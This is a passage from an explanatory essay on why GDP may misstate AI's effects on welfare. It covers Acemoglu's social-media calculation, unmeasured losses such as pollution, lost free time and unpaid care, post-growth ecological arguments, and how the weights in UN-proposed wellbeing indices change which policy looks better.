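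GDP-B has this problem too. It relies on asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product while everyone else keeps it, so it would record a benefit of $53 a month from platforms that many users would pay to eliminate.

Acemoglu assumes that companies could collect the full $53 from each user. Every $53 of revenue then comes with a loss of $19 to users, so the loss per dollar of revenue is 19 ÷ 53, or about $0.36. The next step is to estimate how large such an industry might be:

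- Revenue of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X: $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP
- Spending on IT security: at least $78 billion, or 0.28%
- Spending by attackers, assumed to be a third of that: about 0.09%

These add up to about 2% of GDP. Multiplying 2% by 0.36 gives a loss of 0.72%. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.072%.) AI could therefore appear to raise GDP by 2% while making people as much worse off as a 0.72% fall in their consumption would. The average payment to be rid of the platforms rises from $19 to $30, and the loss to about 1.1%, when students who don't use them are included.

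Acemoglu calls the numbers "merely suggestive" and leaves them out of the main forecast. They have several weaknesses:

- The students are heavier users of social media than most adults, and Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* is careful to limit the finding to those in the experiment.
- The calculation applies their feelings about two apps to Google searches and to computer security, which are very different products.
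- It compares Alphabet's and Meta's worldwide revenue with the GDP of the United States alone.
- Most of the revenue comes from advertising, which businesses buy as an intermediate input, so 2% of GDP in revenue would not raise GDP by 2%.

Acemoglu's largest assumption is that AI will create new harmful products on the scale of today's entire social media and online advertising industry. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that bad new products will outweigh good ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) asks whether anyone uses an AI image generator only because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. Most people seem to use such tools because they enjoy them.

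The objection is stronger for image generators than for AI that people use to compete for attention or jobs. If most applicants use AI to send out hundreds of applications, someone who writes five by hand may never get an interview. That person has to use AI too, even if every applicant would prefer that nobody did. So Acemoglu's calculation shows that growth and welfare can move in opposite directions, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often AI will cause this.

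Another problem with judging AI products by what people choose is that AI can shape people's wants while satisfying them (Ruan 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*). If an AI companion makes its users lonelier, they may pay more for it, and neither sales figures nor surveys of willingness to pay would reveal the harm.

### Losses that never enter the accounts

GDP ignores losses that involve no spending. If a data centre runs on gas turbines, GDP includes the output it helps to produce but subtracts nothing for the smoke its neighbours breathe. If the neighbours buy air filters, GDP may rise. Net domestic product doesn't subtract illness caused by dirty air either.

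GDP also leaves out free time. If managers expect staff with AI assistants to answer messages every evening, the extra work may raise output, but GDP does not subtract the lost free time.

GDP doesn't count unpaid care, so it can err in either direction when care moves between families and paid services. Suppose a grandfather used to help a child with her homework, and her parents replace him with an AI tutor that costs $30 a month. Consumption of tutoring rises by $360 a year, even if the child learns no more and misses his company. If AI instead takes over someone's job and they spend their days looking after a sick parent, GDP no longer includes the care worker the family used to pay, and it doesn't count the unpaid care. Johnston proposes that statisticians treat government payments for childcare and home care as wages instead of welfare, which would at least make some of this work visible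 in the statistics.

Work can also matter to people for reasons other than pay. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, compares how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how exposed each one is to automation. In data from 2013, the most exposed jobs tend to be the least satisfying. That pattern weakens or reverses in data from 2023, which account for language models, because AI can now do some of what teachers, therapists and senior executives do. If a therapist moves to a job that pays the same but feels pointless, GDP doesn't change.

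The comparison can't show how many people will lose work they value. Exposure only means that AI could do some of a job's tasks. A teacher who no longer has to mark homework, for example, might enjoy the job more.

### The ecological case against aiming at growth

O'Neill and colleagues belong to a school of thought called post-growth, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. Its supporters give three main reasons: economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. AI might reverse that slowdown, which would make the use of energy and materials a much more important concern.

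The paper compares five futures for world GDP per person up to 2050, based on other researchers' work. In two of them, AI adds only a few per cent to GDP over a decade. In another two, AI that can do almost any intellectual task makes growth much faster, and in one of these it also improves itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. In the fifth, humanity dies out. O'Neill and colleagues draw each line using a single average growth rate, so the comparison illustrates how far researchers disagree but doesn't estimate how likely each future is. They note that the low forecasts cover only AI systems about as capable as GPT-4, which makes those forecasts look dated by late 2026.

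Their ecological argument is that better technology won't save enough resources to offset very fast growth. When a factory uses energy more efficiently, each unit costs less to make, so its owners produce more. This rebound effect cancels some or all of the energy saving. Humanity has already crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", which are scientists' estimates of how far we can safely disrupt the climate, fresh water, living species and other natural systems.

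Emissions equal GDP multiplied by emissions per dollar of GDP, so the GDP growth rate has a large effect on emissions. In the table, emissions per dollar are assumed to fall by 5% a year, faster than the world as a whole has managed.

| GDP growth per year | Emissions after ten years | Yearly fall in emissions per dollar needed to keep emissions constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 times | 2.9% |
| 15% | 2.4 times | 13% |
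| 30% | 8.3 times | 23% |

Progress that would cut emissions by a fifth in an ordinary decade would let them rise eightfold in a decade of explosive growth.

### Can GDP grow while emissions fall?

Some countries have cut emissions while their economies grew. Emissions produced within Britain have roughly halved since 1990, while its economy has grown by well over half. Part of that fall is because Britain now imports goods it used to make, but emissions from everything its residents consume have fallen too, though by less. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by an independent group of experts, accepts that growth has decoupled from carbon emissions in parts of the world, but not fast enough, or in enough places, to prevent severe damage.

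AI might speed up the shift to clean energy. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that more than 80% of studies predict that AI will benefit the environment, for example by making energy use more efficient. They object that most of these studies look at one application at a time and leave out AI's effect on the size of the whole economy. They also argue that the world already has the technology it needs, since renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels, and that vested interests are the real obstacle. But cheaper technology also weakens vested interests, because a government may find it much easier to persuade voters to accept clean energy when it costs less.

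AI provides some recent evidence of rebound. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the amount of computing done by American AI data centres roughly tripled each year, even as answers became far cheaper. Efficiency clearly didn't reduce total computing, but it didn't cause all of the increase either, because demand would have grown even if prices hadn't fallen.

The table above may be too pessimistic about growth in other ways. It assumes that emissions per dollar fall at a steady rate, but if all energy came from clean sources, further growth would add hardly any carbon. Growth from better software or medicines would also need fewer resources than growth from more cars. These arguments are weaker for land and minerals, which an economy of robots building data centres and more robots would need in enormous quantities.

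O'Neill and colleagues want governments to limit resource use directly, with caps on energy and materials, "compute budgets" for AI, and taxes on environmental damage. A supporter of growth could accept all of these. If a cap on emissions held, emissions couldn't rise however fast GDP grew, and companies would have a strong reason to find cleaner ways to grow. The disagreement is therefore mostly about politics, because post-growth economists doubt that a government committed to growth would keep a cap once the cap started to slow growth.

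Their other proposals go much further. Governments would treat AI as a global commons, turn the leading AI companies into non-profits under collective ownership, and favour AI tools that people control rather than agents that act for them. The gains from AI would fund a guaranteed job for everyone, doing work that markets undervalue, such as environmental restoration. Society would try to meet a minimum standard in health, education, income and other basic needs without crossing the planetary boundaries, rather than maximise any one quantity.

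O'Neill and colleagues also warn that developing AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth at humanity's expense. They give no evidence for this, and AI companies don't train their models to maximise GDP. A more convincing version of the worry is that these companies have a financial reason to release products before making them safe.

### From the 2009 commission to the United Nations' 31 indicators

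Economists have tried to correct GDP for such losses since at least 1972, when William Nordhaus and James Tobin published a measure that added leisure and unpaid work and subtracted environmental damage. Herman Daly and John Cobb's Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (1989) also accounted for inequality, but neither measure replaced GDP.

In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that statisticians shift their emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's well-being and whether it can last. Since then, dozens of countries have adopted broader sets of statistics. Stiglitz is a member of the expert group behind *Counting What Counts*, which the United Nations published in May 2026.

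The group recommends 31 indicators to accompany GDP. Countries already use nearly half of them to track the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Several would measure losses described above, including greenhouse gas emissions, fine-particle pollution in cities, the time people spend on unpaid care, and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. None measures how meaningful people find their work. The group discusses AI only briefly, but says that judging it by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic".

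A set of indicators can show that incomes are rising while loneliness spreads, but not whether the country is better off overall. The group considered two ways to produce a single headline number, but its members could not agree on either. The first would adjust household income downwards in countries more unequal than a fixed benchmark and upwards in more equal ones. The second would make further deductions for poor health, a damaged environment and similar problems.

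### How the weights decide the answer

Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, a working paper for the United Nations Economist Network, do propose a single number. They expect AI to widen the gap between average output and the living standards of a typical household. Their Multidimensional Living Standards Index would cover five areas: work, disposable income, the cost of necessities, economic security and environmental security. They would then combine it with GDP per person into a measure called Gross National Sustainable Development:

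0.5 × GDP per person + 0.5 × living standards index

They also suggest a version that weights GDP at 0.4 and living standards at 0.6. They leave out trust, happiness and other things that are hard to measure objectively, because they think economists and finance ministries would otherwise ignore the result.

Which policy looks better can depend on which of those two sets of weights is used. Suppose a country can adopt AI quickly or more slowly, and adopting it quickly raises GDP but makes jobs less secure and housing near data centres more expensive.

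| | GDP per person | Living standards index | Headline with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Headline with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | +8% | −4% | +2.0% | +0.8% |
| Slow adoption | +2% | +1% | +1.5% | +1.4% |

Fast adoption scores higher with the first set of weights and slow adoption with the second, although the facts are the same. Readers who see only the headline number would not know that the ranking depends on a judgement about how much GDP matters. With the separate figures, they would see the conflict but have to settle it themselves.

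Very fast growth would cause another problem. If GDP per person grew by 30%, the equally weighted headline index would rise unless living standards fell by at least 30%, so it would mostly follow GDP, whose influence it was meant to reduce. The proposed living standards index also includes labour productivity as one of its measures of disposable income, so AI that raised output per worker would raise the living standards score even if wages stayed the same.

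No method of choosing weights avoids value judgements. *Counting What Counts* reviews the main options. Equal weights are simple but arbitrary, and experts' weights depend on which experts take part. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but those patterns don't determine what ought to matter. The group's own broader index would use weights based on people's preferences, for example by estimating how much income they would give up for better health. Economists have good estimates of this trade-off for life expectancy but not yet for most other things.

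Someone still has to decide which separate indicators to include, but a gain in one area can't hide a loss in another. Samans and colleagues accept that this matters for human rights, because better schools can't make up for leaving people homeless. They would publish 40 to 50 detailed indicators every two or three years alongside the yearly headline figure. Ruan suggests that no gain elsewhere should compensate for falling below a critical threshold. That would prevent the worst trade-offs, although people would still have to agree on where to set each threshold.

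Governments also disagree about how many headline numbers to use. According to the United Nations (2026), some want none, some want a few and others want a single index. In November 2026 they resumed talks that should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

Whatever they choose, the figures will have to come out much sooner to be useful in a fast-changing economy. GDP figures come out within weeks, but several of the 31 indicators take two to four years. If AI made GDP grow by 15% a year, the economy could be 75% larger by the time a government learned how the first year of that growth had affected people's lives.
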